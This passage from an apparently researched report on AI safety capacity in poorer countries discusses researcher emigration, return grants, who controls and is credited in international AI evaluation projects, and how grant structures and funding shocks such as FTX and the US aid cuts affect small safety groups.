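No one seems to have published a count of the safety researchers who have left low- and middle-income countries. Agbeyangi and Lukose list emigration among the continuing limits on Africa's AI capacity. As mentioned earlier, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, but that figure covers arrivals from both rich and poor countries. It doesn't show whether fewer people left Nigeria or Peru, or whether those who left went to London or Toronto instead.

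Safety programmes could help to fill this gap, but they often treat a place abroad as a success. The Buenos Aires hub, for example, reports how many of its members have won places in fellowships and training programmes elsewhere. These places benefit the members and probably the field, but the city may lose a future mentor with each one. Recording where former participants live after one, three and five years would cost little, and would show whether a programme is building local capacity or mainly supplying it to other places.

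American policy has recently made it hard to predict how likely researchers are to leave. President Trump introduced a $100,000 fee for certain new H-1B visas, nearly enough to cover the full cost of five fellows in Cape Town. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports that a federal judge ruled against the fee in June 2026, in a case brought by 20 states. An appeals court refused to revive it the following month, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026).

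In September Trump nevertheless extended the fee order to September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). Around the start of October a second federal judge, in California, blocked the fee (Ramesh, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*, 2026). The judge found that the agencies responsible had not followed the proper rulemaking procedure (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). So a small non-profit that wants to hire someone from Lagos next year can't easily tell what the visa will cost.

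Tighter visa rules keep some people at home, but they also give students less reason to train. For nurses and programmers, the second effect can be large. It is probably smaller for safety research, where the number of supervised places limits how many people can train, so tighter rules might leave a few more trained people in Lagos. Without research work there, some would leave the field and others would find a country that let them in.

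Emigration can also take people out of safety work, as in the earlier anecdotes about people who moved abroad for fellowships and ended up making AI more capable. Immigrants may face more pressure than others to make this switch, because if a safety organisation sponsors someone's visa and then loses its funding, a job at a major lab may be the quickest way to stay in the country.

### Return grants and mentoring from abroad

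Researchers who come back can help colleagues who never left. Batista and colleagues describe a study in which the return of an African scientist trained in the United States raised these colleagues' publication output by 12%, by giving them knowledge and contacts. Another study, of high academic achievers from Pacific countries, found that returnees had no greater direct research impact than similar people who had stayed, but were the main route by which research knowledge crossed borders. Much of the benefit therefore seems to reach other people, which is a problem when a safety researcher returns to a department where nobody else works on the subject.

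Some funders, such as the Fulbright programme, which brings foreign students and scholars to the United States, require their fellows to go home afterwards. Researchers in their home countries cited Fulbright fellows 90% more than they cited a comparison group. But an obligation to return serves a safety researcher poorly if they have no job at home, and they may spend the required years doing something else.

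Paying people to return is kinder, and it directly addresses the lack of a job at home. TDR's re-entry grants supported young scientists at their home institutions for three years after a degree or a postdoctoral post. A partner in ARISE told Mutua and colleagues about another programme that gives grants to African researchers abroad who want to re-establish their work in Africa, but added that there was no "silver bullet". For AI safety, a return grant might cover a salary, two students and a computing budget.

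Nobody knows how well such grants would work. McKenzie considers the lack of research on policy the biggest gap in the literature, because economists have mostly studied what happens when migration suddenly becomes easier or harder. Docquier warns that large waves of returning emigrants have generally followed economic growth and reform at home rather than causing them. A grant can bring back a few people who already want to return, which would make a large difference in a field with two or three mentors per country.

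Emigrants can also help without moving back. A Ugandan researcher in London could spend an hour a week supervising a student in Kampala. In the mentor illustration, an emigrant who trains one person a year at home does a third of a local mentor's training, at almost no cost and without a visa. Emigrants can also solve part of the reference problem, because an employer in London who can't interpret a letter from a professor in Kampala may have a Ugandan colleague who can. But good references will also help more students leave.

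Emigrants' links with researchers at home don't always survive. After the European Union expanded, well-connected researchers moved from the new member states to older ones, and collaboration between the new members and other countries fell. Chinese scholars who had worked abroad, by contrast, had 7.3% more collaborators than those who hadn't. An emigrant with a demanding new job may lose touch unless somebody matches mentors with mentees, organises the mentoring and notices when the calls stop.

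### The case for leaving

Emigrating is often clearly the right choice for the researcher. Batista and colleagues report that top students from five countries, including Ghana and Tonga, earned $35,000 to $79,000 more a year after emigrating, an increase of 53% to 600%. A safety researcher may also gain better colleagues, closer access to advanced models and work that matters more to them. A shortage of mentors at home does not oblige researchers to stay, and Batista and colleagues advise governments against trying to restrict emigration.

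The field can also gain from emigration. A country loses safety research only if the emigrant would have done some at home. If a graduate in Lusaka has to choose between a safety job in London and a data job at a local bank, and goes to London, Zambia loses a good data scientist but little or no safety research, and the field gains a researcher.

Time abroad may be the best way to produce mentors for the home country. Suppose 10% of people who train at home become good enough to mentor others, compared with 40% of those who spend several years in a main centre. If 100 people train at home and all stay, the country gets ten mentors. If all 100 go abroad, 40 become good enough to mentor, and if a quarter of those return, the country still gets ten and the rest of the world gets 30. If fewer return, the country has fewer mentors than if everyone had trained at home, but the field still has more.

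The case for emigrating is weaker for a researcher who already supervises students at home. Suppose a lecturer in Accra has three students, reads Twi well enough to spot a bad translation, and receives an offer from an organisation in London. The organisation probably had other good candidates, but the three students may have nobody else to supervise them. The lecturer may still be right to go. A funder could at least make staying a realistic choice by matching part of the London salary, paying for computing and letting the lecturer spend two months a year in London.

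## Who controls a joint research project

The lecturer in Accra who turns down a job in London can still work with researchers there. A joint project could bring the lecturer money, access to models and experienced colleagues. But the lecturer's three students could also end up working as cheap translators and learning very little.

Health researchers have studied both parachute research and extractive collaboration. Saleh, Masekela and colleagues (2022), in *Equity in global health research*, define parachute research as work that outsiders, usually from high-income countries, do in a host country with little or no local involvement or proper acknowledgement of the people, data and infrastructure they relied on. In extractive collaboration, a broader problem, one side supplies data, labour or access while the other controls the questions, the resources and most of the credit. Local researchers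 can take part from beginning to end and be named on the paper, yet have little say in the project.

### Where a partner can lose control

Suppose a safety group in London and a university in Nairobi agree to test a hospital chatbot in Kiswahili. To meet a funder's deadline, the London group writes the application without consulting Nairobi and promises to test how the chatbot handles requests about weapons and illegal drugs. The Nairobi team would rather test whether it recommends fake malaria medicine, but the funder has already approved the plan. *Strengthening research capacity through the medical education partnership initiative* (Noormahomed, Mocumbi and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar problem at Mozambique's public universities, where outside collaborators often set the research priorities.

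London receives the whole grant and pays Nairobi for each answer its staff label. These payments don't cover the supervisor's time, and Nairobi can't hire a student for a year without knowing how many answers will arrive. They also don't cover the university's accountants and offices, which funders call indirect costs. The *Cape Town Statement* (Horn, Alba and colleagues), a set of recommendations that grew out of a 2022 conference on research integrity, lists unfair sharing of indirect costs as a practice funders should avoid.

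The chatbot's answers and the Nairobi students' labels go to a server in London. If Kenya's health ministry wants to know how the chatbot performed, the university has to request its own students' work from London. Odeny and Bosurgi (2022) write in *Time to end parachute science* that foreign researchers' failure to share data during outbreaks such as Ebola and Zika made it harder for the host countries to prevent and prepare for them. Publishing all the data would give the university access, but a larger team elsewhere might then analyse it first, a risk that Horn and colleagues also raise.

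Partners often do the analysis where the senior researchers are, even when it needs no special equipment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes a study that tested an AI system on ultrasound scans of 120 patients from hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria. Researchers in Spain did all the computing and analysis, using one ordinary graphics card. The paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images and records no part for them in the design or analysis.

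The people who analyse the results usually write the paper too. The most widely used authorship rules in medicine count designing a study or collecting its data as a qualifying contribution, but also require every author to help draft the paper or revise it critically. Nyangulu (2023), writing from Malawi in *Global health collaborative research*, says that partners tend to undervalue data collection and that the drafting requirement puts non-native English speakers at a disadvantage. Odeny and Bosurgi add that researchers from high-income countries commonly take the paper with the main results and leave the secondary papers to local scientists.

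Nairobi can also lose control after publication. Six months later the company releases a new chatbot, and London repeats the test with Nairobi's prompts. Nairobi can't do the same because it never received the testing code, and the agreement doesn't say whether it may reuse the prompts. This could happen even if the original paper named every Kenyan who worked on it.

### Paid annotation

Labelling a model's answers is often the easiest way for someone outside the main centres to join a project. Adan and colleagues note that people in the Global South do much of the world's annotation and other AI labour but have little control over how others use their work.

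Someone who takes on a clear labelling task for a decent wage isn't necessarily being exploited, any more than a translator is. But labelling teaches them little about research if they never see the results or discuss the labels. If an annotator in Nairobi notices that many answers are too garbled to count as either refusals or help, and persuades the team to add an "unclear" label, that changes what the study measures and probably its findings, as Dahir's Somali test showed. A project could encourage such suggestions by paying annotators for an hour of discussion each week and giving them a say in the labelling guide.

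Local leadership doesn't guarantee that annotators get paid. SAfriSenti, a South African project that collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to help label them.

### What authorship records show

Health researchers have mostly studied who controls joint research projects by counting authors. In medicine, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who oversaw it.

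*Authorship inequalities in global health research* (Skrivankova, Hossmann and colleagues, 2023) covers articles from a Southern African HIV collaboration with data centres in Cape Town and Bern. *Authorship of Publications Supported by NCI-Funded Grants Involving Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Eldridge, Garton and colleagues, 2024) covers publications from 164 US National Cancer Institute grants. The table also includes a much-cited review of articles published between 2014 and 2016, each about health in a single country in sub-Saharan Africa.

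| Sample | Authors counted | First authors | Last authors | Articles with no such author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of health research in Africa, 7,100 articles | Based in the country studied | 3,753 (52.9%) | 3,122 of 6,819 (45.8%) | 958 (13.5%) |
| Skrivankova and colleagues, 313 articles | Based in low- or lower-middle-income countries | 29 (9.3%) | 9 of 311 (2.9%) | 175 (55.9%) |
| Eldridge and colleagues, 2,428 publications | Based in low- and middle-income countries | 360 (15%) | 251 (10%) | 1,242 (51%) |

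The review's 52.9% makes international partnerships look more equal than they were, because 2,254 of the articles had no collaborators from North America, Europe or another African country. Local researchers were first authors of just under a third of the remaining articles. The share was 23% (191 of 830) when the outside collaborators came only from leading American universities, and 65% (197 of 303) when they came only from other African countries. Similarly, among the studies reviewed in *Climate change and health in the Sahel*, 63% of those with European first authors had a co-author from an African institution, compared with 12% of those with North American first authors.

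The 13.5% is the share of articles with no author from the country studied. Nyangulu describes these 958 articles as having no African co-authors, but at least 70 had authors from another African country.

The HIV collaboration explicitly requires that anyone who provides data have the chance to contribute to the paper, and it aims to include authors from every country represented. The rule seems to have worked, because 150 of the 157 articles based on the region's own data had authors from all the countries that supplied it. But researchers from low- and lower-middle-income countries were rarely first or last authors on the collaboration's publications, even though five of its six countries are in those groups.

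The cancer figures need more caution because some of the publications may describe work done entirely in the United States. Eldridge and colleagues matched publications to grants by grant number and assumed that collaboration with poorer countries was a main purpose of every grant. The figures therefore don't show that half of the studies carried out in poorer countries had no local author. The trend is more informative. Publications with at least one author from a low- or middle-income country rose from 4 of 44 in 2011 to 178 of 391 in 2020, while the share with a first or last author from one of these countries didn't change significantly. American institutions received 159 of the 164 grants.

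A training programme in Mozambique had much better results. *Fostering Sustainable Biomedical Research Training in Mozambique* (Noormahomed, Noormahomed and colleagues, 2022) reports that Mozambicans were first authors of 27 of the programme's 35 papers (77%), compared with 29% in an earlier count by the same researchers. The two percentages can't show how much the programme changed Mozambican research, because the samples are very different. The earlier count covered all 202 papers that staff at the country's main medical faculty and its teaching hospital published between 2001 and 2010, while 16 of the programme's 35 papers came from its own trainees. All 16 had Mozambican first authors, compared with 11 of the other 19. Mozambicans were last authors of only 8 of 34 papers, which fits the shortage of senior mentors that the programme's leaders describe.

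Authorship matters because universities and funders use it to decide who gets promotions and grants, but it is an imperfect measure of control. These studies record where authors work, so a Kenyan professor at Oxford counts as British. The review of 7,100 articles treated anyone who also had a post in a high-income country as an outsider, although reversing that rule didn't change the overall pattern. A first author may have carried out someone else's plan, and a middle author may control the data. The order of names can also be arbitrary. The reports on joint tests by government AI safety institutes list the leading institutes first, but list the other countries alphabetically.

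### How Adan and colleagues coded twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues looked past authorship to ask who controlled each part of an AI evaluation, meaning a test of a system's safety, abilities or risks. Their framework, PAAI, takes its name from four questions:

- **Power:** who decides what to test and how, and who controls the resources?
- **Access:** on what terms, and for how long, can the evaluators use those resources?
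- **Adequacy:** is the test rigorous, and does it suit the place whose decisions it is meant to inform?
- **Independence:** can the evaluators choose, run, publish and repeat their tests without anyone else's approval?

They divide power into two parts. Design authority is control over a study's questions, its measurements and the interpretation of its results. Infrastructure authority is control over the compute, data, funding and model access the study needs. Someone can hold only part of the design authority. In the Nairobi example, local researchers might write some of the prompts while the London partner decides what counts as harm and how to score the answers.

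The team searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents, then settled disagreements by discussion. They sorted the projects by who held each kind of authority.

Four of the twelve, including the ultrasound study, were extractive collaborations, in which outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or part of the design.

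Five were cases of "dependent innovation", in which African researchers designed the work but didn't control what they needed to carry it out or continue it. One was Uhura, a project by Masakhane, an African research community that works on African languages. Its members translated two English tests, one of science knowledge and one of truthfulness, into six African languages. They tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online services, and the companies could have ended this access. OpenAI also provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors.

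The other three had "constrained independence", meaning that African researchers led the design and controlled at least part of the infrastructure, but had limited resources. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a system needs to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips, which would cost a few hundred dollars. Sunbird's independence came more from the grant's terms than its size, because the funder had no say in the design and no company could shut down the project.

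In a fourth arrangement, which Adan and colleagues call "execution without design", someone runs tests that others designed. None of the African projects worked this way, but the European Union's AI Office did in one of the joint government tests.

Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti reached "high" independence. Projects with African-led design but without full control of their infrastructure were rated "partial" at most. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, because independence includes being able to run and repeat a test.

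Some of the coding is also debatable. Under their stated rule, a charitable grant gives a team control of its infrastructure while the money lasts, and company credits give it partial control. They code Lelapa AI, a South African company that trained a small language model with free Microsoft credits, as having partial control. But they code three Masakhane projects that also used credits as having no control, perhaps because those teams also relied on companies for some of the models they tested. Coding the three as having partial control would move them into constrained independence and leave only two projects in dependent innovation, a critique of a medical test and a review of AI in African universities, neither of which ran any models. The link between infrastructure and independence would still hold, but which category a project falls into can depend on debatable coding.

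### Who did what in three joint tests

If African researchers lack control only because their institutions are poor, well-funded partners in similar projects should have more control. To check this, Adan and colleagues coded the roles of all ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes in its three published joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, the February 2025 test that included Kiswahili, and a July 2025 test of AI agents. The table shows each member's main roles, according to the published reports.

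| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | No named role | Labelled and analysed answers | Designed tasks, labelled and analysed answers |
| Canada | No named role | Translated, labelled and analysed | Translated, labelled and analysed |
| EU AI Office | No named role | Commented on the analysis | Ran models |
| South Korea | No named role | Labelled and analysed answers | Ran models |
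| France | No named role | Supplied a cybersecurity test | Supplied tasks, ran models |
| Australia | No named role | Ran models | Ran models |
| Japan | No named role | Led jointly, ran models | Translated, labelled and analysed |
| United States | Led jointly, ran models | Commented on the analysis | Absent |
| United Kingdom | Led jointly, ran models | Led the cybersecurity part, ran models | Led the cybersecurity part, ran models |
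| Singapore | Led jointly, ran models | Led the language part, ran models | Led the fraud and data leakage part, ran models |

The members that led a test also ran its models. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running any models. Canada is rich, so income can't fully explain the difference.

Kenya's role grew between the second and third tests. In February 2025 its team labelled Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In July it also designed ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools an AI agent would use to attempt them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 fraud tasks. The other 69 came from existing public tests, so Kenya's were the only ones written for the exercise. Kenya's tasks brought risks from the region into an international test, but Singapore ran them on its own platform,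 wrote the guides for annotators and led the analysis.

The Kenyan team could investigate less because it did not run the models. The test used two AI models as automated judges, and their verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One judge was a small open-weight model whose developer claims support only for English, which was a reasonable choice because the exercise was partly meant to find out how well such judges work. The obvious next step was to change the judge's instructions and see whether its Kiswahili verdicts improved. France tried different instructions for a judge, and South Korea varied the models' size and settings. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya was able to run a similar experiment.

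They caution that a role missing from these records may only mean that nobody wrote it down, and that reports may describe the leaders' work most fully. The pilot's report named only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records contain no role. The documents also can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. Canada may have offered its Farsi and Cantonese speakers and left the computing to others. Kenya's two tests are also among the twelve African projects, so the joint tests aren't fully independent confirmation of the African results.

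Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which should settle some of these questions. Asking the Kenyan team whether it wanted to run the models, and what stopped it, would reveal more than further coding of the reports.

### Agreements and codes

The easiest remedy is for partners to agree on the terms in writing before the work starts. Malawi already requires foreign health researchers to work with local ones in a "meaningful way", but its guidelines don't define the phrase or mention authorship. Nyangulo proposes that partners agree to share the first and last author positions fairly, and submit the agreement to the research ethics committee with the study plan. The staff who already monitor studies could check that partners follow the agreement.

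An ethics committee may never see a chatbot test that involves no patients, so in AI safety the funder would often have to ask for the agreement instead. The agreement would also have to cover more than authorship. For the Kiswahili project, it could set out who may change the harm categories, who keeps the chatbot's answers, and what happens if the partners interpret the results differently. Most usefully, it could give the Nairobi team a working copy of the test and permission to reuse it.

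The *Cape Town Statement* addresses many of these issues in 20 recommendations. Horn and colleagues ask partners to set research priorities together, define roles early and write budgets that show the full cost to each side. They also ask funders in rich countries to pay local researchers directly, and governments in poorer countries to pay for more of their own research. These are good principles, and a small university could cite them when negotiating with a powerful partner. But the statement is voluntary and doesn't quantify a fair share, so a partner can endorse it without changing much.

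Adan and colleagues propose more specific conditions for joint government tests. Each participant would lead at least one category of harm, including how to score it, and have its own access to the models under written terms lasting several years. Participants would check automated judges in every language and could keep using the tools they had helped to build. They judge that the July 2025 test didn't fully meet any of these conditions for Kenya. With nine participants, giving each one a category could make a test harder to manage and its results harder to compare. Letting each of them keep and rerun the finished test would be much simpler.

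### Journal rules

Journals have more power than codes because researchers need to publish. Since 2022, *PLOS Medicine* has required local researchers to be first or last authors on papers based on global research, according to Odeny and Bosurgi. *The Lancet* rejects papers with African data that don't acknowledge African collaborators.

The ultrasound study shows a weakness in each rule. Its ten African co-authors would probably be enough to meet *The Lancet*'s rule, although they had no recorded part in the analysis. The *PLOS Medicine* rule is stronger, but a study in five countries can't give each country one of two places.

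Saleh and colleagues prefer a published statement in which the authors explain where the research question came from, how they assigned authorship and what they did for local capacity. Readers could then see how the work was divided, which a list of names doesn't show. Cell Press and PLOS had introduced questionnaires on similar subjects, but authors could decline to fill in Cell Press's, and PLOS editors decided whom to ask. In AI safety, such statements would have to accompany conference papers and research posted online as well as journal articles.

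### Local budgets and community-led projects

A partner that controls the money has influence from the start. In Mozambique, a research support centre called MIHER helps the main public university and its partners apply for and manage grants. Between 2015 and mid-2021 it supported 72 proposals, and foreign funders approved 59, worth $16.4 million. If a similar office in Nairobi held the grant for the Kiswahili test, the university could hire the student for a year and pay the London partner for advice.

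Moving the budget to an African institution can also shift the inequality to one between that institution and its partners elsewhere in Africa. The HIV collaboration has one of its two data centres in Cape Town. Researchers from upper-middle-income countries, which include South Africa, were last authors of 36% of its articles, compared with only 2.9% for researchers from low- and lower-middle-income countries. A hub in Nairobi could similarly treat a partner in Kampala as a supplier of data.

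At Masakhane, by contrast, researchers across Africa organise the work themselves. For IrokoBench, people translated three tests into 17 African languages. AfroBench combines existing datasets in 64 languages and has a smaller version that costs less to run. Few outside groups could have recruited people who knew so many languages.

Masakhane's projects still depend on outsiders for resources. IrokoBench drew on five separate sources of grants, credits and model access, each with its own application. Many of the tests were also translated from English, so their questions may reflect what the original writers thought worth asking. But translated tests make it easier to compare how a model performs in English and, say, Hausa, because the questions are the same. Masakhane could keep some translated tests and write others from scratch, as Kenya did with its fraud tasks.

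### When rules backfire

Strict rules might drive partners away. Suppose the London team has three months of funding, but the rules require an authorship agreement that takes four months to approve. The team could test Spanish instead, or translate the prompts by machine and hire Kiswahili speakers online, which the rules might not cover. The Nairobi team would lose the work, the money and the contact with experienced researchers. Nyangulu, Horn and colleagues, and Odeny and Bosurgi don't estimate how many partnerships such rules would deter, so it is unclear whether this would be a rare nuisance or a serious loss.

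Authorship rules can also produce token authors. A foreign team that needs a local name may add a professor who has barely read the paper, which is known as gift authorship. *Systematic review and bibliometric analysis of African anesthesia and critical care medicine* warns that this would undermine the real contributions of African researchers, and recommends involving them early enough to earn first and last author positions.

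Requirements about money, data and code are harder to satisfy with a token gesture. The London team can add a name the night before it submits the paper, but the Nairobi team will know whether it has received its share of the budget and whether it can run the test on its own computer. Most of these requirements are also easy for an honest partner to meet. A funder could ask even a three-month project to give every partner the data and code, and leave negotiations over joint leadership for larger grants, which allow time for them before the work begins.

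## Funding and permanent institutions

A fair agreement protects the Nairobi team only while the project lasts. When the grant ends, the university keeps its copy of the test, but the student who knows how to run it may take a job at a bank. To keep that person, the university needs money to pay a salary between projects, someone to manage the accounts, and a budget that covers several years.

### Living from grant to grant

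Suppose a funder gives the team money for 12 months. Hiring takes the first two. The next application is due four months before the money ends, because the funder needs time to decide, so the team has six months to produce something worth showing. The team will sensibly choose a project that is almost certain to work in that time. It can't responsibly take on a doctoral student, who needs three or four years, or promise a regulator that it will repeat the Kiswahili test on every new model.

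Frequent renewals also create a large risk of a funding gap. A group on one-year grants has to win four renewals in a row to work for five years without a gap. If each application has an 80% chance of success, the chance of winning all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With grants of two and a half years, the group needs only one renewal, so the chance is 80%. A gap of a few months can end a group even if the money eventually comes, because staff who have rent to pay will look for other work.

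Small groups struggle to pay for administration. If a finance officer costs $15,000 a year and funders allow 10% of each grant for administration, the group needs $150,000 a year in grants to cover that salary. Below that level, the researchers do the accounts themselves or pay a larger organisation to receive the money for them.

Funders have good reason to start with short grants, because they often know little about a new group and can learn a lot from a year of its work. Long-term support also doesn't guarantee good research, as the African Economic Research Consortium's record shows. A sensible compromise would be to fund a new group for one year, then for three years if the work is good, and to warn it a year before the funding ends.

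### Who pays

In Latin America, most of the money for work on catastrophic AI risk comes from American and British donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has granted roughly $800,000 in total to build safety capacity in the region, according to an informal estimate. The $77,000 Good Ventures grant for the Argentine scholarship would be about a tenth of that. By comparison, $15,000 stipends for the 126 people offered places in MATS's 12-week summer 2026 programme would cost about $1.9 million.

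Larger sums go to AI work other than safety. Amazon's cloud business and CAF, a Latin American development bank, support the regional model LatamGPT. The national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research but have no identifiable budget lines for safety. Safety researchers can still apply to the councils' general programmes. A proposal to test whether a medical chatbot is reliable in Portuguese might do well, but one on losing control of very advanced AI would probably struggle to get funding.

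In Africa, foreign development agencies are much more prominent. Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) describes a multi-year grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office for a new African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. Both agencies also fund the Global Center's main projects on responsible AI. A three-year grant from IDRC and the Swedish aid agency has supported an AI policy programme at the think tank Research ICT Africa, according to Connected by Data's *Research ICT Africa*.

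The published amounts are hard to compare because they pay for such different things.

| Funding | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, Latin America | Roughly $800,000 | Several grants | AI safety capacity |
| Cooperative AI fellowship, Cape Town | About $205,000 | Three months in 2026 | Training ten fellows |
| Volkswagen Foundation, Africa | €1.87 million | 2026 to 2030 | Research and advocacy on AI governance |
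| Alliance for Africa and Asia | $3.7 million | Announced October 2025 | Social benefits and risks of AI |
| Indian government, "Safe & Trusted AI" | ₹20.46 crore (about $2.4 million) | Five years | Bias, privacy, explainable AI and auditing tools |

The Cape Town total is the organisers' budget of about $20,500 per fellow multiplied by ten. The alliance's total comes from allAfrica's *A $3.7m Initiative Launches to Advance Ethical Ai in Africa and Asia*. Only the funding in the Latin American and Cape Town rows is mainly for AI safety as its specialists understand it. A wider definition, like the one in the African agenda by Segun and colleagues, would include much of the rest.

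Kenya is typical of countries with great ambitions for AI but little public money for research. Thiga (2026), in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence*, reports that foreign governments and multinational companies supply most of the country's AI research funding. The main domestic source, the National Research Fund, opened a call in 2025 for proposals on uses of AI in cultural heritage, so a team that wanted to test chatbots would have had to apply to British or Canadian funders, Google or the Gates Foundation.

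India has much more public money, but very little of it is for safety. The government divided the ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.2 billion; a crore is ten million rupees) of its five-year IndiaAI Mission among seven programmes and a reserve for overheads and contingencies, according to figures it gave the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). Computing capacity gets 44% and Safe & Trusted AI gets 0.2%. The reserve, at ₹102.69 crore, is five times as large as the safety budget.

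Even these sums are planned spending. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the mission spent only ₹19 crore in 2024–25. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, then lowered its estimate to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. If the mission spends the full ₹800 crore and ₹1,000 crore, it will have used about 18% of its five-year budget after three years. It may well spend less, since ThePrint reports that a parliamentary committee found it had used just 32% of its 2025–26 allocation.

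### The collapse of FTX and the American aid cuts

A group can protect itself against a sudden loss of funding by having several funders. Suppose three funders each supply a third of its budget, and each renews 80% of the time. If they decide independently, at least one will drop out about half the time, but all three will drop out less than 1% of the time. Compared with relying on one such funder, the group is much less likely to close but will face smaller cuts more often. It also has to write three applications and three sets of reports. The protection disappears if the same event makes all three funders stop.

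The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founders' charity, the FTX Future Fund, had begun work that February and had committed about $160 million by September, much of it to AI safety and other work on catastrophic risks. The charity's staff resigned as the exchange collapsed, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. Some groups had to give back money they had received. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism organisations, agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's creditors.

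The shock also affected projects that had never taken FTX money. Other funders became slower and more cautious for several months. Nobody seems to have counted how many projects closed in low- and middle-income countries, but organisers there described many projects as frozen, slowed or effectively dead. New and experimental projects probably suffered most, because they had no reserves and no track record with other donors. Groups in Latin America cancelled outreach to students and other newcomers.

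Some of the damage lasted after funding returned in 2023. Young organisers who help pay their family's bills can't wait half a year for a funder to recover, and some had moved on by the time a grant arrived. The scandal also hurt the field's reputation. In anecdotes from Brazil, India and Mexico, professors warned students that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult.

Condor Camp ran its South African event two years after FTX collapsed. The programme therefore survived the immediate crisis, whatever eventually ended it, and it would be wrong to blame every later closure on FTX.

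The American cuts of 2025 were far larger and hit a different set of institutions. In March the government said it had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency, ending about 5,200 contracts. USAID had been managing roughly $40 billion a year. In May the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, stopped issuing awards in which an American grant holder would pay a foreign partner, until it set up a new system for tracking the money. It later let some studies involving patients continue under a temporary arrangement.

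The NIH decision exposed a weakness in how research partnerships usually work. American institutions held nearly all the cancer grants that Eldridge and colleagues examined, so a partner laboratory in Malawi or Peru would generally have received its share through one of them. The laboratory could meet every term of its agreement and still lose the money for its nurses' salaries because of a rule about American accounting. The rule would not have stopped a grant that the laboratory held directly, although the US government could have cut that too.

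Few AI safety groups depended on USAID or the NIH, but their cuts could still affect these groups, because a safety group at an African university may share a finance office, an ethics committee and an internet connection that health grants help to pay for. Other donors are also cutting aid. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would reduce its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Britain funded the African Hub after that announcement, but the grant may be harder to renew.

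The two shocks suggest that a group needs several funders of different kinds. Two effective altruism foundations may both have lost money in the same crash, and two aid agencies may both answer to governments that are cutting aid. A foundation, an aid agency and a local university are less likely to cut funding at the same time. Savings equal to six months of running costs would also have carried many of the small projects of 2022 through the worst of the crisis, but project grants often don't let groups save.

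### Foreign money and local credibility

A professor in São Paulo who learns that American donors pay for nearly every safety programme in the region may reasonably wonder whose questions those programmes are studying. Because of this suspicion, universities that don't want to look like branches of a foreign movement may refuse to create posts or lend their name, which leaves the programmes dependent on those donors.

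The usual defence of foreign funding is that no local money is available, which is largely true. If a Kenyan group turned down a grant from California, the National Research Fund would not replace it. Kenya's other AI research also relies on foreign money, as Thiga shows, and so does much of African health research. DELTAS Africa spends British money, but most people don't regard its malaria studies as British propaganda.

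But the comparison with health has limits. Health ministries want better malaria treatment whoever pays for the trial, but few ministries have asked for research on deceptive AI systems. It is therefore harder to tell whether a local group chose the subject independently or became interested in it because a donor was. There are also fewer safety donors than health donors, and their views are more alike.

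The African Hub's early work suggests that foreign funders don't always impose their own countries' priorities. With British and Canadian money, the hub is working with community organisations to build registers of the harms AI does to women and girls, using what the Global Center on AI Governance calls a "decolonial feminist lens". This differs greatly from the British government's own focus on the security risks of advanced models. But development agencies often favour projects on gender, so the choice of subject could reflect the donors' interests as well as the researchers'.

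The problem is sharper when the money comes from a company. The same centre worked with Google, which sells cloud services to African governments and businesses, on a white paper about cloud policy for Africa and on a fully funded course about the economics of AI. The work may be excellent, but a regulator reading the paper will want to know who chose its recommendations.

Local money would not solve everything, because governments have interests too. Segun and colleagues report that in 2022 the Nigerian government asked Twitter for access that would let it delete users' posts. An institute funded by such a government might be good at testing foreign chatbots but very reluctant to study how the state uses AI against its critics. Sometimes only foreign donors will pay for that research.

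Some governments restrict foreign donations. Indian non-profits must register under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act before they accept money from abroad, and since 2020 they may not pass it on to other groups. A foreign foundation therefore can't give one Indian organisation a large grant to divide among small safety groups, though it could in many other countries.

A group can earn trust, whoever funds it, by publishing its grant agreements, keeping the right to choose its questions and release unwelcome findings, and raising even a small part of its income locally. If a Nairobi hospital pays $2,000 for a chatbot test, the money adds little to the group's budget, but it is good evidence that somebody in Kenya wants the work.

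### Which institutions exist

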